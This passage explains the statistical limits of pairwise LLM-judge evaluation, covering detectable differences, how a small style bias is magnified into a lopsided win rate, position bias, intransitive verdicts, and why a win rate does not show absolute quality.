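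Using two judges lowers the smallest detectable difference at 500 questions to 7.5 points, and by the same formula, detecting a 5-point difference would take at least four judges. The median improvement in 53 published comparisons of win rates was 7.0 points, and 70% of the improvements were too small for one judge to detect reliably. These limits are based on a few judges and systems, so they are only a rough guide to other benchmarks.

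Pairwise comparison can magnify a small bias. Suppose two systems are equally good, but the judge adds 0.1 points on a 10-point scale for one system's style. If the difference between their scores otherwise varies from question to question with a standard deviation of 0.1, the favored system will win about 84% of comparisons. It would look like the clear winner, even though its average lead in a pointwise evaluation would be a negligible 0.1 points.

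Pairwise comparison also has position bias, which pointwise scoring doesn't. In Anand's test, systems won 8.6 percentage points more often when their answer came first, a larger difference than the median published improvement. The effect varied between systems and reached 25 points for one, so researchers can't correct it by subtracting 8.6 points from every result and still need to balance the order of the answers.

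Pairwise verdicts can also contradict one another. In *TrustJudge*, 15.2% of the groups of responses contained an inconsistency, such as A beating B and B beating C, but A not beating C. Most of these involved ties. Using the judge's probabilities to break unclear ties reduced the rate to 4.4%. Comparing every system with one fixed baseline, as Anand did, gives a single ranking but doesn't show whether direct comparisons would agree with it.

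A win rate measures how often one system is better, not how good either is. A process design that costs slightly less than its rival on every task could win 100% of comparisons, and so could one that costs half as much. The winner and its rival could also both be unsafe or fail to converge. Researchers who use pairwise comparison to separate close systems still need a direct measure of quality, such as calculated costs or a convergence rate, to tell whether the winner is good enough to use.
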